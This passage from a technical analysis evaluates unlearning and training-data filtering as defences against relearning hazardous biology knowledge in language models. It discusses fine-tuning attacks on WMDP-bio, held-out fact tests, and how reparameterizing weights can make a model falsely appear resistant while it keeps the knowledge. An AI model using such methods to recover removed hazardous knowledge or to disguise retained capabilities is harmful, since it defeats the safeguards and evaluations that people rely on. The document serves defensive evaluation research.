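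### Separating the attacker's data from the model's memory

A model that relearns quickly may have kept the knowledge in its weights or learned it from the attacker's examples. Relearning time alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, as the random network's score of 0.86 illustrates.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* The tester retrains the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and asks it about the others. Guo and colleagues' experiment with athletes and their sports used the same idea.

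For example, suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 100 unrelated facts, and a tester retrains it on 50 of them. The model could have learned correct answers about those 50 from the retraining data, but the data contain nothing about the other 50. On four-option questions about those other 50, guessing would give 12 or 13 correct answers. If the model gets 40 right, it probably got about three of them by guessing, and the other 37 must have come from information that was still in its weights after unlearning.

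The WMDP-bio trials approximate this test, because the 255 questions used to measure accuracy are not in the training data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the RepNoise model passed 60% accuracy after training on about 180 questions (30 updates of six questions each). It then answered roughly 75 more test questions correctly than before. It is unlikely to have learned that many answers from 180 other questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

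But some of the gain must come from something other than undoing the defence, because the undefended model also improved by more than 12 percentage points in about 20 updates. It may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, or some training questions may have helped with related test questions. A clean test needs facts that can't be worked out from each other.

The test is also better at detecting knowledge than at proving its absence. If the model fails on the other 50 facts, they may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short or used a poor learning rate. The test also measures knowledge in the weights rather than I(Z;Y), the quantity in the RepNoise argument. A model could have I(Z;Y) = 0 at one layer while the weights of other layers still store everything needed to answer.

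### Models that never saw the hazardous text

A developer can avoid having to remove hazardous information from a model by never training the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this by filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training data, and presented the filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering. The project released models with 6.9 billion weights, including one trained on heavily filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

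In the February 2026 evaluation, the filtered model looked very resistant. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it took 126 updates to pass 60%, longer than with any of the nine training methods, and at 10⁻⁵ it still hadn't passed after 510 updates. But the evaluation compared it with versions of Llama rather than its own unfiltered counterpart, so other differences between the models could explain the delay. The filtered model also scored 40.8% before the attack, well above guessing, so general biology knowledge or cues in the questions must be enough to answer part of the test.

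In the October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered models directly. They fine-tuned all the weights with plain gradient descent for 293 updates, one pass through 1,173 WMDP-bio questions, and tested the models on 100 other questions. They ran each attack with three seeds, which changed only the order of the questions. They also attacked a reparameterized copy of each model that computed the same function as the original.

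| Model | Updates to 60% on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, reparameterized to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, reparameterized to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In the first two rows, the filtered model appears to resist relearning better. In the third row, it no longer has an advantage on the training questions. In the last row, the unfiltered model is slower than the ordinary filtered one. The change that caused this delay takes little compute and no training, so a developer could publish a model that seems to resist relearning but still contains all the hazardous knowledge.

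Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for parameterization. Results on the held-out questions, which are the better measure of what the weights contain, don't fully support this. On those questions, the reparameterization closed more than half of the original gap of almost 15 points, but the fast version of the filtered model still trailed the unfiltered model by six points. With 100 questions and three seeds, that difference could be chance or the real effect of the missing data.

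Rosati and colleagues also tried to speed up relearning in the filtered model but not in the unfiltered one, which might also have a faster version. A fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and this number of updates, which is easier to defend. Training for thousands of updates, or on hazardous documents instead of test questions, might show a clearer difference between the models.

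Filtering may also be useful even if relearning is fast. A model trained without a particular fact can't output it until someone supplies it, and an attacker may not have it. This benefit depends on the fact being hard to find and hard to derive from the biology that stayed in the training data.

### What relearning time can reveal about information

A model with no defence can appear to resist harmful fine-tuning if it is tested at only one learning rate. In 2024, Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and its harmfulness score afterwards was 0.03, lower than before the attack.

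The learning rate also affects comparisons between models. In the WMDP-bio results, RepNoise took at least 5.5 times as long as the undefended model at the lowest learning rate, 1.3 times as long at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 1.5 times at 10⁻⁵ and 3.3 times at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Each model's released weights, and the information in them, are the same in all four trials, so no single ratio can measure how much information the defence removed.

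Relearning time can depend on how a model is parameterized even after the learning rate is tuned. When Rosati and colleagues reparameterized the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model, its relearning time fell from 280 updates to 25, with the best of three learning rates used for each version. Both versions relearned fastest at the highest rate, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. They ran the comparison with one seed and plain gradient descent, and an optimizer such as Adam could give a different result.

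Slow relearning is weak evidence that information is missing. The tester may have chosen a poor optimizer or learning rate, or someone may have arranged the weights to make learning slow. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on the shortest relearning time, which a better attack could lower. Failed attacks don't set a lower limit, however many there are, because an untried attack might still work.

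Fast relearning can be much stronger evidence if the test uses facts the attacker didn't supply. If a model recovers those facts, its weights must have contained them or information it could derive them from. This conclusion doesn't depend on the optimizer, because one successful attack is enough. Without held-out facts, fast relearning may only show that the task is easy to learn, as with the one-weight model that learned its task in a single update.

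A comparison with a model that never learned the material can also help, if the two models are otherwise alike and the tester tunes the attack for each. If the model that had information removed learns faster, that suggests some of the information remains. But slower relearning doesn't mean the information is gone. The scrubbed BERT-Tiny model took longer to relearn than the pretrained control, although a simple classifier could still extract some information about the removed topics from its activations.
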